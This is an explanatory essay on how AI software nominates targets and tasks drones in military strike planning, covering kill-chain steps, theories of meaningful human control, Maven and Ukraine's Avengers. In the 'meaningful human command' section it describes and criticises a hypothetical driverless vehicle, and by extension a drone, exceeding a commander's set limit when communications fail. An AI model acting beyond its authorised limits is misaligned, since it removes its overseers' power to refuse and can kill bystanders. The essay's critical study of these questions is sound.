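# Human control over AI that tasks drones and proposes military strikes

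## How a strike is planned and where AI enters

Targeting is the military work of deciding what to attack, in what order and with which weapon. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* includes buildings, people, equipment and organisations among possible targets. It treats choosing between them as a commander's job, done with help from intelligence analysts, aircrews, planners and lawyers. Those people used to do nearly all of the searching and sorting themselves. Software now does part of this work. It scans imagery, translates intercepted messages, ranks suspects and proposes which aircraft should go where, and a person then approves or refuses the result. Advanced militaries already use such technology, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, according to *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive account by the British monitoring group Airwars and the AI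 Now Institute.

The person who approves a strike therefore has formal power over an attack that machines have mostly prepared, but may not be able to recognise a bad proposal and stop it. That depends largely on where in the process the mistake arises.

### Days or minutes

Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about early enough to include in a plan. For American air operations, the plan is an air tasking order, which assigns missions for about 24 hours and takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare. Staff usually work on five of these orders at once, from one under assessment to one that is still a statement of aims. Each target on the draft list has a file with what the target does for the enemy, several possible weapons, and estimates of the civilian harm each weapon would cause and the odds that it reaches the target. The commander then approves, rejects or changes the list, under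 the procedure in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the latest public edition of US joint targeting doctrine.

Dynamic targeting handles targets that turn up too late to be included in the plan. The U.S. Air Force stresses that its steps are essentially the same as those of deliberate targeting and that only the timing differs. It also warns against equating "deliberate" with fixed targets and "dynamic" with moving ones. Planners can schedule strikes on most mobile targets, and a building that analysts have watched for weeks may become a target only when a certain person enters it.

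A dynamic strike may have to go from detection to attack in minutes. One team in the air operations centre then has to check the strike's legality, choose the weapon and estimate civilian harm, in parallel where possible. Several staffs would otherwise spread this work over days. The Air Force acknowledges that compressing the decision adds risk, including to non-combatants and friendly troops, because people have less time to coordinate.

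### A truck beside a barn

Airmen call the six steps of dynamic targeting the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. NATO forces commonly use a close variant that adds "exploit", as Italy mentions in a reservation to *AJP-3.9* (2016), NATO's targeting doctrine. For example, suppose a surveillance drone films a truck turning off a main road at dusk and stopping beside a barn, in a district from which the enemy fired rockets last week.

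The find step ends with a detection worth examining further. Someone used to have to watch hours of drone video to notice the truck, and could miss it. Recognition software can now mark every vehicle in the frame, and anomaly detection can compare satellite images from different days and flag the barn because the traffic around it has changed. Under the Joint Chiefs' procedure, staff can pursue the truck at once, pass it to the deliberate planners, discard it, put it on the no-strike list, or record it as unknown and keep looking. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer at this stage, but staff may find it harder to give when software assigns every vehicle a label and a score.

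Fixing the truck means establishing what it is and exactly where it is. American doctrine places positive identification in this step, and analysts traditionally made the identification by pointing more sensors at the object and comparing what they showed. Software can now propose the identification. It can classify the vehicle by its shape, match a phone in the cab to a registered owner, and translate the driver's messages. In Airwars' fictional strike, a drone's software watches four people load a truck. It labels the cargo as large boxes or crates and, from the people's size and gait, labels them as military-aged males. The video does not show what is in the boxes, and a man of military age is not necessarily a soldier. More data can help only if the sources are independent. A mistranslated message and a risk score computed from it are one piece of evidence, even if a screen lists them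 separately.

Then the truck drives on, and somebody has to track it. Crews did this by eye, steering the camera. The obvious mistake is to lose the truck behind the barn and pick up a different one, so staff who lose the track must normally fix the target again, and perhaps find it again. Tracking software can keep a marker on the vehicle, and several drones can share the job. If the software switches trucks without registering the break, the officer who looks at the map later may see an unbroken line.

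Officers make most of the decisions in the fourth step, which is confusingly named "target". They check the truck against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They then choose a weapon, estimate the harm to people nearby, and put the options to whoever has authority to approve. American weapons planners have long used models to estimate the likely damage from a target's size, shape and hardness and the weapon's height and angle of fall. AI adds the ability to draft a whole course of action, a plan that matches drones and weapons to targets and sets the order and timing. The Joint Chiefs rule out deciding a strike that may kill civilians "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process", so a person must weigh the plan.

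But in the Joint Chiefs' scheme, that person receives a target that has already been identified, located and prioritised. If the truck is carrying onions, the mistake happened earlier, at the fix step. The choice of missile, the timing and the casualty estimate can all follow correctly from that mistake, so an officer who reviews only the plan will find nothing wrong with it.

The engage step offers a second chance. The crew must receive and understand the order, and doctrine calls for them to confirm that the target is hostile and to keep watching until the end for changes, such as a family climbing into the truck. How long that chance lasts now depends partly on the weapon. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles and then dives on its target), could pursue a selected target even after losing the data link, according to Just Security's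 *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. An operator who has lost the link can no longer call the weapon back. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, while the drones carried software that could adjust the flight path without a radio signal, pick out targets and detonate on impact.

In the last step, assessment, analysts compare images from before and after the strike, a task well suited to change-detection software, and recommend whether to attack again. The first assessment covers the target's physical condition. Analysts can tell from a burnt-out truck that the weapon hit it, but not who was driving, so a wrong identification can go unnoticed at this step too.

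This compression did not begin with AI. The 2018 doctrine already allowed for a single armed aircraft to find and attack a target, with the first five steps done on board and a "much abbreviated" approval.

### When one system's advice becomes another's order

A decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses information and recommends actions, leaving the formal decision to a person. The US military's Maven is the best-known example. These systems typically produce target nominations, which are proposals to consider a particular object or person for attack. Drone tasking means deciding what each drone does, where, when and under which limits. It includes orders to observe as well as to strike.

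The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The US Congressional Research Service notes that these categories depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is, and that no agreed international definition exists.

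So an autonomous weapon can be much simpler than a decision-support system that isn't a weapon. Israel's Harpy drone could detect and attack enemy radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s. Just Security also cites the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that can reportedly carry out the whole chain without an operator.

The separation is much less clear once the systems share data. In the truck example, recognition software on the surveillance drone labels the truck a weapons transport and sends the label to a decision-support system, which raises the barn's score and nominates the truck. Tasking software receives the nomination and diverts a second drone to look. That order may not need anyone's approval, because it is only for surveillance. The second drone films the place that the first one pointed to, and if both drones carry the same recognition software,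 they may well make the same mistake. The decision-support system now reports two sightings and recommends a strike. An officer presses "approve", which turns the recommendation into an order, and the coordinates go to an armed drone.

The Pentagon's definitions would class that armed drone as semi-autonomous because an operator selected its target, even though the operator did so by accepting the only proposal on the screen. Just Security argues that the definitions need updating for this kind of arrangement. They focus on the weapon, but AI that proposes courses of action is used before anyone aims a weapon, and autonomy may come to lie more in a network of linked systems than in any one of them. It can also be unclear which target a human has selected. In one of Just Security's examples, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks sighted twenty minutes earlier,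 and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one, because the human judgement concerned a formation that no longer exists.

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting. Its chief digital and AI officer promised that human judgement would stay at the centre of every targeting decision.

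### In, on and out of the loop

That promise is usually described in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot use force until a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets, and nobody is in a position to intervene. The first arrangement roughly matches what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons, and the second roughly matches what it calls "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons.

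Whether an operator is in the loop or on the loop depends on how a force uses a machine as much as on the machine itself. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, meaning that the drone can fly the entire mission while a person supervises. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on whether to attack, which would put the operator in the loop. A change of policy could move the same drone from one category to the other without any change to its hardware.

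An important difference between having a person in the loop and on the loop is what happens when that person does nothing. If the officer in the loop hesitates over the truck, it drives away, but if a supervisor on the loop hesitates, the strike goes ahead. That is a good reason to prefer having a person in the loop for most attacks on people, and it is probably why officials use the phrase so readily.

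People use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely. US defence policy neither contained the phrase nor banned autonomous weapons, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, written before the policy's 2023 revision. The standard in the Pentagon's directive is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording that American diplomats have described as deliberately flexible.

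In April 2026 the US military revised its targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg reporters saw the text, which anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (NDTV carried their article as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). The document says current systems keep a human in the loop, meaning that a human initiates the action. This is a stricter test than requiring a human to authorise it. If software finds a truck, nominates it and proposes the strike, and an officer approves, the officer has authorised an action that the software initiated. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may well be true if it means a human authorises the action, while ceasing to be true if it means a human initiates it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*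 (2026) ordered an update of the weapons directive within 90 days, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early October.

The label also gives no information about what a person in that position is able to do. In a fictional story from Airwars, an analyst must confirm or reject an algorithm's rating of a man called Christo, who scores seven out of ten for likely membership of the opposing army, just enough for the system to class him as a fighter. The analyst does not speak the dialect of the text message that raised the alarm, which Christo wrote, and the translator is unavailable. The analyst has three minutes to review his social media posts, contacts and location records, but skips the remaining evidence and confirms the rating. Command quickly signs off and sends a drone. The story was invented by opponents of this use of AI, so it is not evidence of how often such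 things happen. It does show that two people can be in the loop without either being able to discover that the machine was wrong.

A supervisor on the loop nominally has less control than an operator in the loop, but may well have a better chance of preventing a mistake if they are watching one drone follow one truck for ten minutes, with a clear picture, a working abort switch and no other tasks.

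Existing American rules partly address this. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a weapon that cannot keep to its limits must end the engagement or request further input from the operator, and the relevant personnel must be able to understand and audit its technology and data sources. But these requirements concern weapon systems, and it is unclear how far they apply to the software that found the truck, identified it and drafted the plan.

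Armed forces can truthfully report that a person approved every strike even if that person didn't know what the target was, had no time to question it, or couldn't have stopped the attack. Campaigners for "meaningful human control" want the person who approves a strike to have that knowledge, time, and power to stop it. Without them, the person may only be signing off on a choice the software has already made.

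## What makes human control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a criticism of a British government promise. In March 2013 a defence minister told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The next month Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons and the law, replied that this was too vague to mean much. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) points out that somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, so even a fully autonomous weapon is under human control of a sort. The Ministry of Defence had also written in 2011 that letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be legal.

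The group wanted human control over each individual attack and set three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission and the weapon's effects, including why a particular object was identified as a target. A person has to start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must also be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 (2015) later said more bluntly that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction. The group was thinking of autonomous weapons, but the requirement to know why an object was identified as a target applies at least as well to software that nominates targets for a person to approve.

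The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly and was a major theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in May 2014. In 2016, delegates received a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), titled *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*. According to The Cove, an Australian Army discussion site, 42 states jointly backed the phrase in September 2025. But the UN expert group now prefers "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026).

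### What pilots already do

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), written for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, tries to define the phrase by comparing what campaigners said with how armed forces already used weapons. It gives the example of a person in a room who must press a button whenever a light bulb goes on, firing a weapon each time, and who therefore fires the weapon but hardly controls it.

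A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range also relies entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds. Horowitz and Scharre think that this pilot does have control. The pilot combines the readings with what he or she knows about the weapon, the possible targets and the wider situation, and judges whether the shot is lawful and appropriate. From cases like these they draw three components:

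- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful.
- Developers have designed and tested the weapon, and the force has trained its operators, so that people can control it effectively.

The requirement of "enough information" is deliberately modest. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons, asked in 2014 for "full contextual and situational awareness" and a means of quickly aborting any attack. Horowitz and Scharre object that commanders have lacked full awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody could recall a stone once it was launched. We learn little about what autonomy changes from a definition that almost no past use of force would meet.

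Their account also allows people to rely on one another. A pilot who bombs a planned target does not have to repeat the analysts' work, because the analysts are responsible for their part. This works less well when software has identified the target, because the officer who approves the strike may be relying on a judgement that no person made, and it is unclear who is responsible for it.

### Tracking and tracing

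In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, base their test for meaningful control on a theory of free will by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may recognise a reason to help a stranger in danger outside but be unable to leave the house. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon, its software and the people around it as one decision-making process, and set two conditions that it must meet to be under meaningful human control.

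The first condition, which the philosophers call tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. One correct answer does not prove that it does, because tracking also depends on how the system would have behaved if the facts had been different. For example, software that checks a target for children should report them only if they are there, and should do so whenever they are. The philosophers illustrate a failure with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but did so by looking for snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, software could correctly label a truck at dusk a weapons transport only because most of the weapons transports in its training footage were filmed at dusk.

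Tracking doesn't have to be perfect, and somebody has to decide how reliable it must be for the purpose. The reasons can be those of a designer, a legislator or a commander instead of the operator's. They can also be bad reasons, so human control doesn't guarantee that a strike is right. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the philosophers say that the weapon is under meaningful human control and that the commander is culpable.

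The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects. This understanding can come before the attack. Similarly, a drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the time of a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

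An organisation can easily have both kinds of understanding without any one person having both. In one of the philosophers' examples, the programmers know the machine's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that the decisions are theirs but overestimate the machine. No one meets the condition, even though everyone has acted in good faith. Requiring another person to sign the approval form wouldn't help unless that person also knew the machine's limits.

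### Five questions about an approval

These accounts reduce to five questions for an officer reviewing a proposed strike, though the questions don't appear in quite this form in any of them.

1. Does the person know what the system can and cannot do? Training and tracing both require this. The person need not understand every calculation, which may be impossible. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that people with good judgement can use a system they don't fully understand, provided they know enough about how it functions.
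2. Does the person have information that is independent of the system? Without it, the officer can check the plan but not the identification behind it.
3. Is there time to use that information?
4. Does the person have real power to refuse? Wood and Rebera point out that people in or on the loop may be unable to step in for physical or psychological reasons, whatever the procedure allows.
5. Does the person answer for the result, and know it?

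A "no" to any of the first four questions can be enough to turn an approval into a formality. An hour for review helps little if the reviewer has only the software's own summary, and a second source is of little use to someone with no time to open it. The fifth is different because knowing that they will have to answer for a strike may make people more careful, but it can't give them information they don't have. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming someone who lacked the relevant control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

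In another version of the example, the truck beside the barn really is carrying rockets. The same software recommends the same strike to two officers in different headquarters, and both approve it.

Major Pratt had one morning of training, on which buttons to press. The proposal on his screen shows the label "weapons transport", a score of 0.91 and two sightings. He doesn't know that both sightings come from the same recognition software, or that the software performs badly at dusk. The next proposal will arrive in forty seconds. He can approve this one with one click, but to reject it he must telephone a colonel and write a justification. He assumes that the intelligence section has checked the identification, while the section assumes that he will check it.

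Major Holm has seen the software's test results and knows that it often mistakes farm crates for rocket crates in poor light. She asks an analyst to describe the raw video before he sees the software's label. She sends the driver's intercepted call to a linguist, who hears him discussing launch times. A drone has enough fuel to watch the barn for another hour, so she takes fourteen minutes to decide. If she doesn't answer, the strike doesn't go ahead. She rejected two proposals last week, and her commander asked why and accepted her reasons. She approves this one, knowing that she will have to defend the identification at a review.

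Both strikes destroyed a truck full of rockets, and both files show that a named officer approved. But Holm's approval depended on what was in the truck, while Pratt's depended only on what the software put on his screen. If the cargo had been onions and the software had made the same mistake, Pratt's screen would have looked the same and he would have approved. Holm's analyst would have described sacks, her linguist would have heard a conversation about market prices, and she probably would have refused.

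Holm could still get it wrong. The linguist might mishear, or Holm might defer to the score anyway because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. The five questions establish whether a person is in a position to catch a mistake, but can't predict whether that person will. The truck might also drive off while Holm is checking.

### Is the phrase too vague?

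Horowitz and Scharre worried that "meaningful human control" could become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase that appears to settle the problem but only shifts the argument to what "meaningful" means. CNAS (2015) told the UN talks that the three components helped to explain current practice, but took no position on whether states should adopt the concept. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, note that even supporters of the requirement disagree about its content. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, set out to resolve an ambiguity in the philosophical accounts.

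Vagueness alone is a weak reason to drop the idea of meaningful human control. The law of war already forbids attacks that would cause "excessive" civilian harm, and soldiers have to apply that rule even though, as Article 36 observes, nobody can say exactly when harm becomes excessive. The more practical danger is that any force can claim to meet a standard that sets no threshold. The American wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is open to the same complaint.

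More specific tests reduce the problem. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes assessing a system by time, geography and discernment. The five questions are specific enough that Pratt fails and Holm passes, but they leave open whether three minutes would have been enough for her and how independent a second source must be.

It makes more sense to read "independent of the system" as independent of the particular conclusion that the person is asked to approve than as independent of all machines. A pilot firing beyond visual range would fail the second test, and so would much of modern air and naval warfare. A radar return and a flight plan can be separate evidence even if both reach the pilot through computers, whereas two labels from one classifier are not. The power to refuse also needs to exist only before launch, so a missile doesn't fail the test just because nobody can recall it.

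### Does checking throw away the speed?

Armed forces buy these systems partly to act faster than an enemy. Hepworth and colleagues argue that direct human control cancels this advantage and needs a communications link that an enemy can jam. They see little sense in building an autonomous system and then restricting it until it no longer acts autonomously.

Some weapons can clearly be under meaningful human control without a person approving each shot. By 2015, at least 30 countries had defensive systems that could shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft on their own, because an attack might arrive too fast for a person to respond. Horowitz and Scharre still count these systems as controlled because people set the rules of engagement, decide when to switch the system on, and watch it so that they can switch it off. Incoming missiles are also easy to tell apart from most other objects.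 Even the British doctrine note of 2011 was optimistic only about "easily distinguished targets in low clutter environments" and predicted little benefit in crowded cities and coastal waters.

A truck in a farming district is much harder to identify, and it is not about to hit anyone in the headquarters. The software has already saved time by finding it among hours of video, and Holm uses fourteen minutes of that time to check it. Some real targets will escape during such checks, and a commander whose troops are under rocket fire may reasonably accept a shorter one.

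Preparation can make a short check more useful. An article in The Cove imagines an Australian commander who has ninety seconds to approve an AI-recommended strike, with thirty seconds for the legal adviser to speak. The commander improvises a procedure and the strike goes well, which the article attributes to luck. It suggests several remedies, including a script of five questions for the legal officer, starting with whether the target is lawful on verification held "independent of the AI". A script saves time deciding what to ask, but someone still has to have collected the independent evidence beforehand.

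### Control before the attack

Another reply to the speed problem is to exercise most of the control earlier, through design, testing, targeting rules and orders. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a disagreement over whether an operator must still start each attack. Peter Asaro and others insist that a human operator must make this "near-time decision". Roorda argues that no operator need be involved at that stage if commanders have properly followed a procedure such as NATO's. They would then use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and they would clearly be to blame if they used it elsewhere.

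The philosophers agree with Roorda that control doesn't require anyone to be close to the attack in space or time, as the drunk driver example shows. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, since requiring commanders to assess a weapon doesn't make them able to do it. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including its range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, how much supervision the mission needs, whether staff could deactivate it at once, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained.

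Opaque software makes meaningful human control even harder. Wood and Rebera point out that users may not know what mistakes a system could make, and so can't set limits that would prevent them. Developers may also retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the old version. In one of their examples, software flags an unarmed person as a threat for reasons its users could not have predicted. A human checks the video and sees no weapon, so no attack follows. If the same software had been inside an autonomous weapon out of radio range, nobody could have stopped the attack.

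Early and late control therefore serve different purposes. Testing may show that the software wrongly labels one farm truck in twenty as a weapons transport, and a commander can respond by forbidding its use at dusk. But a person or a system still has to look at a particular truck to tell whether it has been mislabeled. Early control might be enough on its own where a wrong identification is very unlikely to kill a civilian, such as on a short mission in a stretch of sea with no civilian traffic. The case for Asaro's near-time decision is much stronger in a village.

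### Commanding a machine instead of controlling it

Hepworth and colleagues would replace the phrase "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They credit the new term to a 2023 paper by Devitt, who suggested that people record in advance what an autonomous weapon may do, much as patients write directives about their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army. A commander explains an operation's purpose, intended result and limits, and subordinates, which can now include machines, decide how to carry it out.

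In one example, a badly wounded soldier needs evacuation, but the airspace is too dangerous for aircraft, so the commander uses a driverless ground vehicle. It offers three routes. The commander chooses a partly hidden one, ranks concealment above speed, and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3% and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7%. The vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour while it is underway and approves it.

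This arrangement keeps working when the communications link fails, and it lets the commander concentrate on the purpose and the risks instead of steering. It also fits the way armies already assign responsibility, through a chain of command. The commander has time to think and compare options before the mission, which may be better than having forty seconds to decide in front of a screen.

When a commander gives a machine a broad order, no human reviews each case. The commander can have independent information about the mission, but not about a target that the machine has yet to find, and may lose the power to refuse a strike if the communications link fails. The commander also has to know much more about the machine, because a broad order leaves it more room to do something unexpected. Hepworth and colleagues accept that it may not always be possible to predict what the machine will do,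 and that mutual trust, a principle of mission command among people, does not carry over to machines. A lieutenant who receives a broad order can understand that attacking a truck full of onions is outside its purpose, and can be punished for doing so anyway. If a machine makes that mistake, responsibility has to fall on a person who may not have known about the truck.

The detour is the most troubling part of the example, although Hepworth and colleagues treat it as a success. When the vehicle could no longer ask, it exceeded its limit because doing so served the commander's wider purpose. That seems sensible when the purpose is to get a wounded man to a surgeon. But suppose Holm orders a drone to destroy rocket trucks and to ask her first if there are bystanders. It finds a truck with a family beside it, and the link is down. If the drone follows the same logic as the ambulance, it fires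 before she can object. The Pentagon's rule that a weapon in this position must stop or ask is safer.

The proposal does not prevent a commander from adding a similar rule, requiring a machine that has lost contact to hold fire when it reaches a limit. But an enemy could then stop some strikes by jamming the link, which is one of the weaknesses that meaningful human command is supposed to remove.

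## How AI systems propose targets and strike plans

Major Pratt's screen showed a label, a score of 0.91 and two sightings. Software had reduced video, radar returns, intercepted calls and old intelligence files to those few items. Such software is meant to leave most of the material out, because nobody could read it all. But it also leaves out some of the doubts about that material, so an officer can't weigh them.

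The main example here is the US military's Maven Smart System. Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to find objects in drone video with machine learning. The present system, whose core platform is supplied by the software company Palantir, combines many kinds of intelligence and can carry a proposal through to the weapon. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for a Georgetown University research centre, reports that every American combatant command had licences for the system by early 2026. The Pentagon and Palantir publish little about how the system calculates, so the scores in the truck example below are invented.

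### From the farm road to the screen

The software must first work out which readings belong to the same object, which is called data fusion. By 2024 the version of Maven at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Suppose a radar records a vehicle on the farm road at 45 miles an hour, while a drone's camera tracker records one at 38. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, by the philosopher Davidovic (2026), uses these speeds as an example of readings that probably come from one vehicle, because the sensors have different delays and viewing angles. The software merges the two readings into one dot on a map. There could have been two vehicles, but anyone who looks at the dot later sees only one, with no sign that the sensors disagreed.

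Image recognition software takes the video frames and returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Maven's training data included at least four million images of military objects that people had labelled. The score reflects how strongly the model favours a label, given the images it was trained on, which is different from the chance that the label is right. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that classifiers can be wrong with high confidence. A model trained on sharp pictures may do badly on blurred ones. If a model gives 0.55 to "weapons transport" and 0.40 to "farm lorry" but passes on only the first label, the next program receives no indication that the scores were close.

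Once the truck is labelled, software compares it with existing records, such as who owns a phone in the cab, earlier reports about the barn, and the no-strike list. Maven does this by converting data from different sources into a common format, so that a vehicle in one database can be linked to a person in another. The result is a single target record, which may not show how strong each link is. For example, a phone registered to the driver and a phone that was once 200 metres from the truck can both appear as "associated device". Records can also be out of date. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe American air planners who keep separate copies of target lists in spreadsheets, where someone working from an old copy may attack a place that has since moved to the no-strike list. A shared system should prevent this, which is one of the best arguments for having one, but its records will still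 be out of date if nobody updates them.

Ranking turns many such records into an ordered list. A simple method multiplies a target's importance by the confidence in its identification. A suspected rocket launcher worth 9 points, with a confidence of 0.5, gets 4.5. A supply truck worth 4 points, with a confidence of 0.95, gets 3.8. The launcher ranks first even though there is a 50% chance that it is something else. An officer who sees only the ranks can't tell whether a target is first because its identification is certain or because it would be very important if the identification were right.

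### Matching weapons to targets

The next stage pairs targets with weapons, which involves two jobs. Weaponeering means choosing a weapon that would have the desired effect on a particular target. A tank and a bunker need different weapons, and putting a building out of use for a week takes a different weapon from destroying it. Allocation means distributing the available aircraft and weapons across all the targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI is unlikely to do weaponeering reliably, because that work still takes experienced people, but is very well suited to allocation. They compare allocation to the parcel scheduling problems that FedEx and Amazon solve every day.

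In the textbook version of allocation, a program minimises the value of the targets that it expects to survive:

Expected surviving value = Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here Vᵢ is the value of target i, pᵢⱼ is the chance that weapon j destroys it, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the plan sends weapon j to target i and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the truck is worth 10 points, a radio mast is worth 6, and there are two drones, each with a 70% chance of destroying the truck or a 50% chance of destroying the mast. Sending both to the truck leaves an expected 6.9 points of target value undestroyed (10 × 0.3 × 0.3, plus 6). Sending one to each leaves 6 (10 × 0.3, plus 6 × 0.5), so the program proposes one for each.

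The calculation assumes that the truck has been identified correctly. A planner could lower the truck's value to account for doubt, but that would still count a farmer's death as a gain, only a smaller one, when it should count as a loss.

The officer receives a plan with a target, a weapon, a time and a button to approve it. In Maven this happens in the Target Workbench, where users approve or reject targets, put them in order and send them on. Once a person approves a target, Maven automatically sends its details and the firing orders to artillery units, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Nobody has to retype the coordinates, which removes a common source of error but may also remove a chance for someone to notice a problem, such as a target in the middle of a village.

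### Maven in the Iran war

American officials have described the use of AI in the 2026 war with Iran in fairly general terms. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI tools could turn processes that used to take hours or days "into seconds". Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* quotes a sworn declaration in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the military had used AI to deliver more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. In the passages quoted, neither man mentions a language model or says which steps the AI carried out.

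The Washington Post reported that Maven was then running on Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic, and that the system analysed classified satellite and surveillance data to suggest targets, locate them and rank them by priority. Anthropic withdrew from Maven in 2026. Other press reports said Maven could process fewer than 100 targets a day at first, about 1,000 with computer vision, and 5,000 after language models were added. These figures measure capacity, not the number of strikes or correct identifications.

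A language model that summarises forty reports about a barn can leave out an important sentence, but it has far less influence over the result than a model that chooses the barn and the reports. Official statements and press accounts don't make clear which of these Claude was closer to. In September 2025 the head of the agency then running much of Maven said that by June 2026 it would begin sending commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated".

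At a Palantir conference in 2026, Stanley also demonstrated a Maven tool that recommends which bombers and munitions to assign to which targets. He described selecting a target as "Left click, right click, left click." That describes how easy the software is to use. A careful officer might spend an hour considering the decision before the final click, but the clicks alone would not show whether the officer had done so.

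### Delta and Avengers

Ukrainian units share a digital picture of the battlefield through Delta, a command-and-control system. Within Delta, an AI platform called Avengers analyses drone and camera feeds and marks enemy equipment. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People validate the targets, decide which ones warrant scarce munitions and manage the risk of escalation, and Avengers does not fire weapons itself. Ukrainian officials describe the platform as a filter for human judgement, not a replacement for it.

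Twelve thousand a week is about 71 an hour, day and night. The number of distinct objects is unclear, because a tank that three drones film can count three times unless the software links the sightings. According to the article, exhausted reviewers may end up rubber-stamping detections they can't re-examine. That is a reasonable inference from the volume, but the figure alone doesn't show how Ukrainian reviewers behave. A shortage of drones may help a little, since a unit with six drones and two hundred detections has to choose among them. But it will tend to choose the most valuable targets, which, as the ranking example showed, aren't necessarily the ones identified with the most certainty.

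The Cipher Brief contrasts Avengers with Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor built to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each shot. Octopus has more autonomy in the usual sense, but its task is much narrower.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments on the planning part of this process, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software companies and a military coding team built tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and tested them in simulated combat in Las Vegas. The results below come mostly from Air Force public affairs staff, who have an incentive to present them favorably.

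The first experiment, in April, was about deciding which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against something on the battlefield. Battle managers worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with new software. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that average decision time fell to one-seventh, and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions as people did and made errors about as often. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the unaided scenario came first.

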